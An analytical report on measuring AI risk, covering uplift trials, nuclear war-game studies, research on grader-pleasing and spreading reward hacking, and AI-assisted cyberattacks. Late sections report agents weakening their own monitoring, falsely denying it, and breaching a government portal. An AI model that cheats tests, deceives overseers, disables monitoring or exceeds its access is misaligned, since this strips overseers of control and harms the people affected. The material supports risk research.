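The relationship can also run in the other direction, with the danger from AI as the baseline threat and rivalry as the multiplier. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen expect that an AI arms race would tempt states or companies to cut corners on safety. If they were still cutting corners when they built a system as capable as a person at most tasks, the result could be catastrophic.

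In the worked example, a rivalry that doubles the danger from AI raises d from 1% to 2%. The pure framing cannot express this, because twice zero is still zero. The reversal also affects what happens when p falls. Better policing might halve the risk from hackers without changing d, as in the table. But if the risk fell because two hostile governments settled their differences, they would also have less reason to rush their AI systems into use, and d would fall too.

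Bales describes a similar reversal, in which a crisis multiplies the threat from AI. An AI takeover seems less plausible in a stable society that notices the attempt and organises against it. In a society in crisis, AI systems might already hold a great deal of power before they tried to take more, and people might not agree that anything was wrong until it was too late. A less capable system could then succeed, and it would need less desire for power to think the attempt worthwhile. Bales presents this as support for existing arguments about takeover, not as an independent argument. If those arguments are wrong, there is no takeover risk of this kind for a crisis to multiply.

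AI can cause the rivalry that makes AI more dangerous. A state that fears its rival's progress may speed up its own programme, which frightens the rival. The formula can't represent this loop because it treats the multipliers and d as fixed. It estimates the risk at one moment, so an analyst would have to recalculate it as each side responded.

### How far the comparison with climate holds

Unlike AI, climate has no aims and doesn't adapt to countermeasures, and rivals don't deploy it against each other.

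A threat doesn't need aims to do direct harm. Climate change has none, yet it harms people directly, so a climate version of the formula also needs a d. An AI system without aims can also start harm, as when a faulty controller opens the wrong valve. But aims do affect how large d might become. A flood reaches whatever lies on low ground, whereas a capable system pursuing a goal against its operators' wishes could look for the weakest safeguard and try another if that one held.

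Adaptation is a more serious problem for the model. Engineers can estimate how much damage a sea wall will prevent because the sea doesn't respond to the wall, whereas hackers respond to defenses by looking for gaps. Suppose half of all successful attacks on a company come through its email and half through an old server, and the company secures the email. If the hackers who used email give up, the number of successful attacks falls by half, but if they switch to the server and do equally well there, it doesn't fall at all. Human attackers adapted long before AI, and armed groups adapt to drought, but AI can help attackers find the next gap faster, and an AI system might itself adapt to the safeguards around it. If it behaved well only when someone was watching, testers would measure a smaller d than the one that applied outside the test.

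The equation keeps the same form when rivals deploy AI, but m then depends on their choices. A government can give its own defenders an AI system before attackers get one, whereas it can't choose which countries a drought hits. The multiplier can also change faster for AI than for climate. Carbon dioxide already in the air will keep warming the planet for centuries, while a developer can cut off access to a model in a day, although it can't recall copies people have already downloaded.

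Deliberate use also makes the multiplier harder to measure. Conflict researchers could compare wet years with dry ones because rainfall doesn't depend on local politics. But criminals choose whether to use AI, and the first to do so may be the most skilled, who would have stolen more anyway. In that case, anyone who simply compared gangs with and without AI would mistake the effect of skill for the effect of the software. Experimenters can avoid this problem by assigning AI at random, but only with volunteers.

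## What experiments show about AI as amplifier and as source

### How an uplift trial works

In an uplift trial, researchers give volunteers a difficult task and randomly assign them to use either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. With enough volunteers, the two groups should be about equally talented, so a large difference in their results probably comes from the model.

The second group keeps internet access because uplift is the gain over what an attacker could use anyway. OpenAI's early 2024 study of large language models (LLMs), *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, adopted this as a principle for measuring AI's risk. Anthropic likewise compares its Claude models with the internet because that is the easiest alternative to get.

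If a share c of the internet group and a share a of the AI group succeed, AI made success a/c times as likely. For example, if 10% succeed without AI and 20% with it, the ratio is 2. This ratio is the closest researchers have come to measuring m, the number by which AI multiplies a threat.

A trial measures only part of m, however. Of the four quantities that Murray and colleagues multiply together, it mainly measures the chance that an attempt succeeds. It can't show whether AI would tempt more people to attack, because the organisers decide how many people try. The volunteers also don't want to hurt anyone, and they needn't hide from the police or explain to a supplier why they want a particular chemical. If AI doubles success on a task, the number of attacks may not double, and there may be none.

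### Novices in a laboratory

Two trials in 2024 found no significant uplift from AI on tasks related to biological and similar weapons, according to a comparison of human studies in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). Most early trials tested planning or finding information, so they did not show whether AI helps people with hands-on work.

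*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States who had no experience of biological laboratory work. Five had AI and five had only the internet. The AI group tended to do better, but ten people are too few to establish whether AI helped. Trials in a real laboratory are also expensive and can take months to plan and run, and by then developers may have released better models.

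*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial so far, run in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory and up to 39 four-hour sessions, but received training only in safety and how to use language models. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to a group that could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off. The other 76 had the internet, with AI blocked.

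The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. With only nine successes in total, the trial couldn't show whether AI reduced people's chances of success or more than doubled them. It did rule out a huge effect, such as a tenfold increase, which would have meant about 50 successes in the AI group.

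Far more people completed part of the work than all of it, so partial progress is more informative. Hong and colleagues split the work into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate than the internet group on 21 of them. In growing cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded against 55% of the internet group. This difference was just short of statistical significance overall, but it was significant among the volunteers who came to nearly every session. In an unplanned analysis, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range, 0.74 to 2.62, includes 1, which would mean no effect.

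Active Site, which ran the trial, reports in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that this was less than many specialists had predicted. Based on the chat records, one reason may be that the models gave useful step-by-step help with routine procedures but often gave wrong answers when a task required analysing genetic sequences, and novices were poorly placed to notice. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it became more confident that it would have helped them.

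The result applies to beginners using mid-2025 models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than beginners, since they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. They are more likely to succeed without AI, so even a small multiplier could increase the risk they pose by more than a large one does for beginners.

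### Tests on a screen and in system cards

Novices gained much more when the whole task was on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. They report that people with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Accuracy was about 17% with language models and about 5% with only the internet, so the multiplier in the sense of a/c was between three and four.

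This study was less rigorous than the laboratory trial. The researchers assigned people at random only for the long programming tasks. In the written tasks, ten people alternated between working with and without AI. Everyone knew which condition they were in, which may have affected how hard they tried. But the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 2.63 to 6.87, so chance is unlikely to explain the result.

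Novices with AI beat experts using the internet on three of the four problem sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert results. The models alone often beat the novices using them. Almost 90% of the participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

It is tempting to conclude that gains on a screen don't matter as long as the laboratory remains hard, but the arithmetic is less reassuring. Suppose an attacker has to get past a digital stage and then a physical one. If AI raises the chance of passing the digital stage from 5% to 17%, and the chance of passing the physical stage stays at 6%, the overall chance rises from 0.3% to about 1%. The attacker will still almost certainly fail, but the multiplier has carried through in full. (Real attacks have more stages than this, and answering a set of problems isn't the same as passing one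 of them.)

AI developers also run uplift trials, but Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) found that only Anthropic, out of seven companies, had reported one by mid-2025. In Anthropic's trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and graders marked the plans against a list of key steps. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework* gives the uplift as 2.53 for the model Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. These figures are a poor guide to m because they come from marks for written plans, and a plan can earn two and a half times the marks of another and still lack an essential step.

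In April 2026, Anthropic reported two uplift trials in its system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) for Claude Mythos Preview. According to *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of the card, participants in the virology trial made an average of 4.3 critical errors with this model, compared with 6.6 with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. None of them produced a complete protocol. In the other trial, on planning a biological catastrophe, the assessors found no plan that was both highly uplifted and likely to succeed.

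Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial of whether the developer's new model helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than another model, Kimi K3, did. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Comparing two models makes sense for a company deciding whether its own release adds to the danger, but it doesn't measure the total increase over the internet. If one model doubles success compared with the internet, and each of three successors improves on the last by half, every release after the first looks like a modest step, yet the final model multiplies success by 6.75 (2 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5).

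Anthropic's judgements about its own models go further than the laboratory trial's findings. In June 2026 the company judged that Claude Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It also judged, with less confidence than for earlier models, that Mythos 5 did not reach its threshold for helping to make novel weapons. *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of the later Mythos 5.1, says the company treats several of its models as able to give people with basic technical training significant help with known chemical and biological weapons. These judgements don't contradict the trial, because they concern newer models than those Hong and colleagues tested. But they rest on evidence other than a large laboratory trial, and the reviewers asked Anthropic to run more tests with people.

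### Hacking before and after agents

AI generally made no statistically significant difference to how many novices completed simulated cyberattacks in a recent trial, even though hacking takes place entirely on computers, where AI might be expected to help them more. The research institute RAND ran the trial for the British government between September 2025 and January 2026. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, gave 157 people three simulated attacks, each a chain of steps, and let half of them use leading AI models. Almost everyone failed the two harder attacks, with or without AI.

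AI raised the completion rate on the easiest attack by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 for people with technical backgrounds. Novices gained most on the opening questions. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave beginners enough basic skill and motivation to continue. If that also happens outside a trial, AI would raise both the number of people who try to hack and their chance of success, and the two effects would multiply. Safeguards also got in the way, as models refused at least one request from half of the participants with AI.

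RAND researchers superseded this result within a month of publishing it. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an AI agent, using models available in April 2026. The agent solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The people running it gave simple instructions that contained no real hacking knowledge, and stepped in only when a program got stuck. In the earlier trial, volunteers had failed the harder challenges after eight hours with the chatbots of 2025.

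The change is too large for differences between volunteers to explain, even though this wasn't a randomised trial. It also shows how a small uplift can become a very large one. When a person had to understand each answer and act on it, their lack of skill limited what AI could add. The agent removed that limit by doing the work itself, so the novice had to supply only the intention. For the harder attacks, the multiplier is almost meaningless because it compares near-certain success with a baseline close to zero.

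In the challenges, however, nobody was monitoring the target systems, repairing them or locking the intruder out. Sperisen and colleagues point out that AI may also be strengthening defenders. The result also does not carry over directly to biology, where somebody still has to do the physical work.

### Language models in nuclear crises

Researchers use war games to study how AI might affect conflict. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play two-player games as leaders of nuclear-armed states. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games. On every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and then chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action could differ from the announced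 intention. The program occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one to simulate an accident.

In 95% of the games, both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, which includes putting forces on alert and making threats. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (Singer, 2026) repeats the inaccurate version of this result that spread in the news, that the models "reached for the nuclear trigger" that often. Actual use was less common, though still frequent. Each model played 14 sides and used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, on between 9 and 12 of them. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, twice because of the accident rule and once because Gemini chose it.

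Payne also found that no model made a concession in any of the 21 games, although the list included eight ways to do so, from a small gesture to complete surrender. The models did sometimes reduce the level of violence. When one side took a nuclear step, the other backed down only a quarter of the time.

Deadlines had a strong effect on GPT-5.2. In games without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons as one of the six sides it played and lost every game against the other two models. With a deadline, it used them as all eight sides it played and won three-quarters of its games. A tester who saw only the games without deadlines would have thought it the safest of the three models. Each deadline came with its own scenario, though, so the story may explain part of the difference.

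The games measure how models behave when they are in charge, but not how much AI multiplies the danger of war, because no human leaders played the same games for comparison. Payne cites a 2024 experiment that made such a comparison in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found language models significantly more aggressive than national security experts. The models in the games also faced no real losses, and their instructions may have encouraged boldness. The instructions cast one leader as unpredictable and fond of risk, and some scenarios said that the government's survival was at stake.

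Some security writing leaves such limits out. Nazir and Imtiaz (2026) write in *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, an article for the US government's Irregular Warfare Center, that the simulation "proved that AI systems do not observe the nuclear taboo", but twenty-one games between three models can't prove that about AI systems in general.

Singer objects to the whole scenario, arguing that no government is likely to let a machine decide on nuclear war. Elected leaders think too highly of their own judgement to hand over their most important decision, and voters would punish them for suggesting it. Authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share power. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Singer also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's armed forces, none of which concerned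 nuclear decisions.

The argument is persuasive about the decision to launch but weaker about everything that leads up to it. Nazir and Imtiaz point out that the agreement between Biden and Xi left out the systems that detect attacks and advise leaders. They give the example of an official whose AI system reports a 94% chance that missiles are on their way, but who can't reconstruct how it reached that figure. The official could keep full authority and still make the decision the machine suggested. Singer replies that leaders wouldn't blindly follow advice that went against their own judgement, but advice, good or bad, works by changing people's judgement.

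Singer worries that AI makes human leaders more likely to start a nuclear war, which is a multiplier claim. Singer points to arms races, shorter warning times, and faked images and unreliable analysis that lead governments to misjudge their rivals. Leaders have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to check a warning of nuclear attack and respond. Singer writes that missiles that steer around radar, partly with the help of AI, can cut this to less than ten minutes. The evidence comes from history and current weapons programmes, not from experiments. An experiment could test the claim about unreliable analysis by randomly assigning an AI adviser to some human crisis teams and comparing their decisions with those of teams without one.

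### Models that try to please the grader

The aim came from a person in the uplift trials and from the instructions in Payne's games. To learn whether AI can be a direct source of harm, the term d in the formula, researchers need to observe what a system does when nobody wants it to misbehave.

The Federation of American Scientists worries that training may teach a model to win approval. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intended, nobody can tell by watching the model whether it has learned to pursue the developers' goal or the grader's approval.

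*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to isolate how a model's behavior depends on what it has learned about its grader and its developer's leaders. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of a single training run. They made two copies of a version and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. In the other's, the grader rewards honesty, while the leaders want the task finished by any means. The copies were otherwise the same, so any difference in their behavior came from what they had learned about the grader and the leaders.

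Both copies then took a test in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish their work only by using it. The figures show how often each copy broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leaders want honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leaders want the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

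The gap between the two copies grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late version lied when it believed that lying would score well and mostly kept its word when it believed the opposite. In both cases, it acted against the leaders' wishes. The pattern was similar in a second test, which pressured the model to falsify official reports.

Højmark and colleagues also tested whether later versions were simply more obedient to anyone they had read about. They set the grader, users, OpenAI's leaders and European Union law against each other on harmless matters of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader's influence grew during training, while the relative influence of the other three changed little. The rise was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two, and the researchers don't know why.

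There was no hostile human in this experiment. The researchers did plant false beliefs, but the documents described only what the grader and the leaders preferred, with no examples of an AI system lying and no instructions to lie. The readiness to act on the grader's wishes had grown during ordinary training meant to make o3 more capable. The late version would therefore still break its promise if there were no criminals or enemy states.

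But these versions of o3 had received no safety training, and the public never used them. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can produce this tendency, but it doesn't measure how strong the tendency is in commercial models. Safety training might weaken it. Safety training might also teach a model only that graders reward honesty, and the model would then pass honesty tests without valuing honesty. Højmark and colleagues regard this possibility as a reason to distrust good scores.

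### Cheating that spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) examines what happens when AI agents can see each other's work. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, counting each working session as one agent. Every agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade tricks to get around the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't finish. An honest agent could report the fault or hand in correct code and fail the test.

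Seven percent of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. The teams had been told, in one sentence, that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests, and Vaid traced the difference to that sentence. In later rounds, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate cheat and have the work accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

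Agents in the same team might cheat for the same reasons without influencing one another, so Vaid also planted records and varied how many accepted cheats they contained.

| Model | No cheat in the record | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Seeing a single accepted cheat made gpt-4.1 cheat more than nine times as often. It only about doubled cheating in gpt-5.6-luna, which already cheated so often that its rate had little room to rise. Here the baseline threat is misbehaviour by AI, and the multiplier is other AI. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. That may not hold for every Claude model or setting, since Vaid cites another study in which the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more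 often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

Rejecting a cheat did not stop other agents from copying it. When the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, gpt-5.6-luna's copying rate fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw them cheated. A desire to please the grader can explain why acceptance had a strong effect, but not why agents copied rejected work. Vaid suggests that the record also showed agents how to cheat, since a teammate's cheat was their only example of code that passed the faulty test.

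The cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, each able to see six neighbours' work. Vaid planted one cheat in each network and labelled nothing as accepted. The share of agents that cheated reached 30% after a few rounds when honest agents stayed silent, and 12% when they posted warnings. Warnings worked much less well in a separate test with small teams when the record showed the cheat as accepted. Despite a warning, 82% of agents cheated when the record had that label, compared with 20% when it had none.

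In these experiments, only the experimenter who planted examples wanted the agents to cheat, and the first team experiment had no planted examples. But people created the conditions for cheating by setting an impossible test and announcing that passing it was enough. Companies could easily do the same by accident, since real software tests have faults and many firms automatically accept code that passes.

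The cheating harmed nobody. For similar behaviour to cause a disaster, agents would have to control something dangerous, the shortcut would have to do damage, and every person and program checking their work would have to miss it or react too late. Neither study estimates any of those chances, so neither can estimate d. The cheating also did not always last. All 3,055 agents in Vaid's large networks followed the rule when they moved on to a second problem. In a different experiment, agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, with an empty record, and 70% of them cheated again.

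## What attacks and AI incidents show

In RAND's hacking trial, the volunteers attacked systems that nobody was defending, and they had nothing to steal. Real hackers want money or secrets, and their targets try to stop them, so records of real attacks can test the multiplier claim under conditions that trials leave out. But real hackers aren't randomly assigned to use AI, which makes it harder to separate AI's effect from other differences between them.

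### Faster attacks in late 2026

In the second half of 2026, hackers began using programs that run much of a cyberattack on their own. Security agencies call these agentic offensive frameworks. The operator sets a goal, and AI agents choose and carry out the steps, often against many targets at once. These programs began as tools for organisations to test their own defences. Attackers adopted the best known, ARTEX, within weeks of its release in July 2026, according to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026).

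On 24 November, three officials at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but gave no count (*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, NCSC, 2026). They saw nothing new in the weaknesses that attackers were exploiting. They said that the AI frameworks work faster than people, search exhaustively, learn at once from failed attempts and cost little to run (*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, Martin, 2026). *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports effects on victims ranging from outages to hackers taking over their systems. The officials thought that good security practice would prevent nearly everything they had seen.

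The FBI gave a similar warning on 5 December. Its *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) describes a shift towards "largely automated cyberattacks" and dates the campaigns to at least October. The FBI named no victims or suspects. Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) explains that the bureau writes "super intelligence" instead of "AI" because of a Trump administration executive order. The US cyber agency CISA said the same week that it had responded to "numerous" incidents, but it didn't separate attempts from break-ins.

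Microsoft says that Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state, used ARTEX in an attack on customers of the software company ConnectWise. The group's AI agents tried to sign in to the cloud systems of more than 2,250 customers. In several attacks, the group gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation. The security company CrowdStrike linked ARTEX to another Chinese group, Vapor Panda, which targeted more than 200 organisations and planted malware at nine of them. An FBI alert from November, reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), describes attacks on South Korean financial institutions that exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. In Argentina, a hacker chose a healthcare organisation as a target and gave an agent only rudimentary instructions, and ninety minutes later the agent had found and exploited a weakness.

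In each of these cases a person wanted the attack, as the multiplier framing assumes. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, says more generally that AI is unlikely to change hostile actors' goals but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency.

The British and American agencies describe the gain differently. The NCSC officials wrote that the frameworks give the typical attacker no new capability, while the FBI wrote in its November alert that they let people with minimal technical expertise run complex operations against many targets. Both could be right, because a capability that typical attackers already have may be new to beginners. If beginners gain most, new groups should appear. Microsoft and CrowdStrike named groups that they already tracked, but security companies can name known groups more easily than they can identify new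 ones, so the published cases don't show whether beginners gain most.

### Japan's breach reports

Japan has the best public numbers. Companies there must report personal data leaks to a regulator within three to five days of discovering them. The monthly figures come from the Personal Information Protection Commission's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026), a summary of recent leaks caused by unauthorised access.

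| Month in 2026 | Reports | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 |

The daily rate of reports rose fivefold between September and the first half of October. In the previous fiscal year, the regulator had received 1,256 reports, or about 3.4 a day, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026).

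The table counts reports, though, and one attack can produce several. When a company stores its data with a contractor, both may report the same leak, and an attack on a cloud provider can affect many of its customers. If a single attack on a provider with 300 customers produced 301 of October's 830 reports, the total would represent 530 attacks, or 33 a day, still more than three times September's rate. The regulator also counts reports by the month it receives them, so some of October's may concern earlier break-ins. Companies must report suspected leaks as well as confirmed ones. The table may also miss attacks, because it leaves out government bodies and companies in sectors such as finance and telecommunications that report through other ministries.

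The regulator doesn't mention AI in its figures. Nippon.com writes that many of the breaches "are thought to be engineered" with AI's help, but doesn't say what share.

### Why a rise doesn't measure AI's share

The number of attacks in which hackers used AI can be larger than the number that happened because of AI. Suppose hackers made 100 attacks in a month before the frameworks appeared and 150 in a month afterwards, 120 of them with AI. Hackers used AI in 80% of the later attacks, but if nothing else changed, AI added only 50 attacks, a third of the total. The other 70 AI-assisted attacks replaced ones that hackers would have made by other means.

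If something else did change, the estimate of 50 is wrong too. Better security might have cut the number of attacks to 80 without AI, in which case AI added 70. Or a growing market for stolen data might have raised it to 130 anyway, in which case AI added 20.

Attacks can rise sharply for reasons other than ARTEX. The "nationally significant" attacks handled by Britain's NCSC rose from 89 to 204 in the year to August 2025, according to Security on Screen's *UK experiencing four ‘nationally significant’ cyber attacks every week*. ARTEX didn't exist yet, though earlier AI tools may have contributed. The rate then held at about four a week, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026), even though AI models were improving quickly.

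The British statements of autumn 2026 also seem to conflict. In June, the Five Eyes agencies had warned that AI would transform hacking within months. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software companies then issued security patches at record rates, but that no comparable rise in attacks had appeared by 22 September. On 3 November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had still seen no rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC dated its marked rise in AI-assisted attacks to September. The evidence may have taken weeks to reach officials. Or, since the NCSC's statement covered only AI-assisted attacks, hackers may have switched to AI faster than the total number of attacks grew.

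A better estimate would compare attacks that the frameworks make easier with attacks that they don't. Suppose attacks on systems exposed to the internet rise from 100 a month to 300, while thefts by bribed employees rise from 20 to 30. Since the thefts grew by half, the internet attacks would probably have grown by half without AI, to 150. AI would then have doubled them, adding 150 a month. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It gives the right answer only if both kinds of attack would have grown at the same rate without AI, and if criminals didn't switch from bribery to hacking because of AI.

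Removing a tool could also let researchers compare attacks with and without it, much as conflict researchers compare dry and wet years. ARTEX's developer removed it from GitHub, a site for sharing code, on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies kept spreading. One count found 8,427 ARTEX control consoles exposed on the internet between June and late November, and 90% first appeared after the removal. Some belong to security researchers, so the count doesn't measure attackers, but it shows that the removal produced no period without ARTEX to compare with the weeks before.

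Investigators could instead take a random sample of break-ins and look for signs of an agent. The FBI lists several, such as fast decisions and rapid changes to failed requests. Investigators would have to correct for how often defenders notice each kind of attack, because according to the NCSC, today's frameworks are noisy and easy to detect. If half of all attacks use a framework, and defenders notice 80% of those but only 40% of the rest, then two-thirds of the attacks they notice will involve a framework. The sample could also understate the use of AI, since a hacker who used it only to write a convincing email leaves little trace of it.

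AI companies see some of what investigators miss. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and 67.3% of them had used AI to write malicious software, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). But everyone in that sample used AI, so the sample can't show what share of hackers use it. It also excludes anyone who used another company's model or ran an open one, and the NCSC says attackers now combine the frameworks with cheap open models.

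The evidence that AI speeds up attacks is much stronger than the evidence about how many attacks it adds. Few human teams could try thousands of customers' systems and reach privileged access within three hours. But nobody has published a figure for m, the factor by which AI multiplies the threat, based on comparing attacks made with and without AI.

### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. *North Korean hackers suspected in record $6.3 billion Binance crypto theft* (Scripps News, 2026) reports that a US cryptocurrency-tracing company soon pointed to North Korea. *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the FBI and the Secret Service then blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group.

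Binance's own investigation found an intrusion that lasted months. EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) reports that a tampered download for software developers, a fake recruitment process and Binance's internal AI tools helped the thieves reach the devices of engineers who worked on its wallets. The Korea Herald's *Binance says fake job interviews, AI tool used in $6 bln theft* (2026) also describes the AI tool as internal. Binance said that 98% of the affected token assets were back in place by 31 October. This limited customers' losses, but it doesn't show that the thieves returned anything.

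The thieves had the intention and the patience, but the AI belonged to the victim. Ori Segal, a security executive, told The Jerusalem Post that this was the only new part of the theft, since the other steps needed no AI. In the formula that multiplies threat, vulnerability and consequence, the AI tool increased Binance's vulnerability, as a careless employee with the same access could have.

The theft might still have happened without the AI tool. Suppose the thieves had three independent ways to reach the engineers, including the tool, and each had a 30% chance of working. Their overall chance of getting through would be 66% with the tool and 51% without it. On these invented figures, the tool raised the risk by nearly 30%, even if the thieves got through that way.

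The size of the theft also doesn't measure AI's effect. Gabbard had estimated that North Korean hackers stole $2 billion in cryptocurrency in all of 2025, and this one theft was three times as large. But a few very large thefts account for most of such totals, so a single success can triple the total from one year to the next.

### Espionage by an AI agent

A year before the Binance theft, hackers used an AI agent to carry out most of an espionage campaign. Anthropic described the campaign in November 2025 in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. A group that Anthropic was highly confident worked for the Chinese state directed Claude Code, the company's coding agent, at about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated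 that the agent did 80 to 90% of the work. People chose the targets and stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation.

The 80 to 90% is a share of labour. If people do only 10 to 20% of the work, they can run five to ten times as many operations in the same hours, provided nothing else limits them. In this campaign, the agent's mistakes limited them, because people had to check what it reported. It sometimes reported login details that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery.

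The campaign was misuse because it would not have happened without the group, even though the agent chose most of the steps. It would still have been misuse if the agent had done 99% of the work.

### Incidents with no hostile human

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Four days later, the company described two recent cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*.

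OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation, but that the cause could be "benign" over-persistence, meaning the agents pressed on too hard with their tasks. Over-persistence could explain why an agent would remove an obstacle, but it explains the false denial less well, unless the agent had lost track of its own actions. Weaker monitoring is a risk factor rather than a catastrophe in itself, because it matters only if an agent later does something the monitoring would have caught.

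In another case, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. The Australian government didn't learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

This breach would have happened even if every hacker had been arrested. It counts as an accident if the agent mistook the portal for one it had permission to use. If the agent instead treated the lack of permission as an obstacle to its task, it was pursuing something nobody wanted, and the breach counts as misalignment.

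Martin reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, in most cases by basic means. Testers in such evaluations typically ask a model to break into something, so they wanted an attack, but not on a real system.

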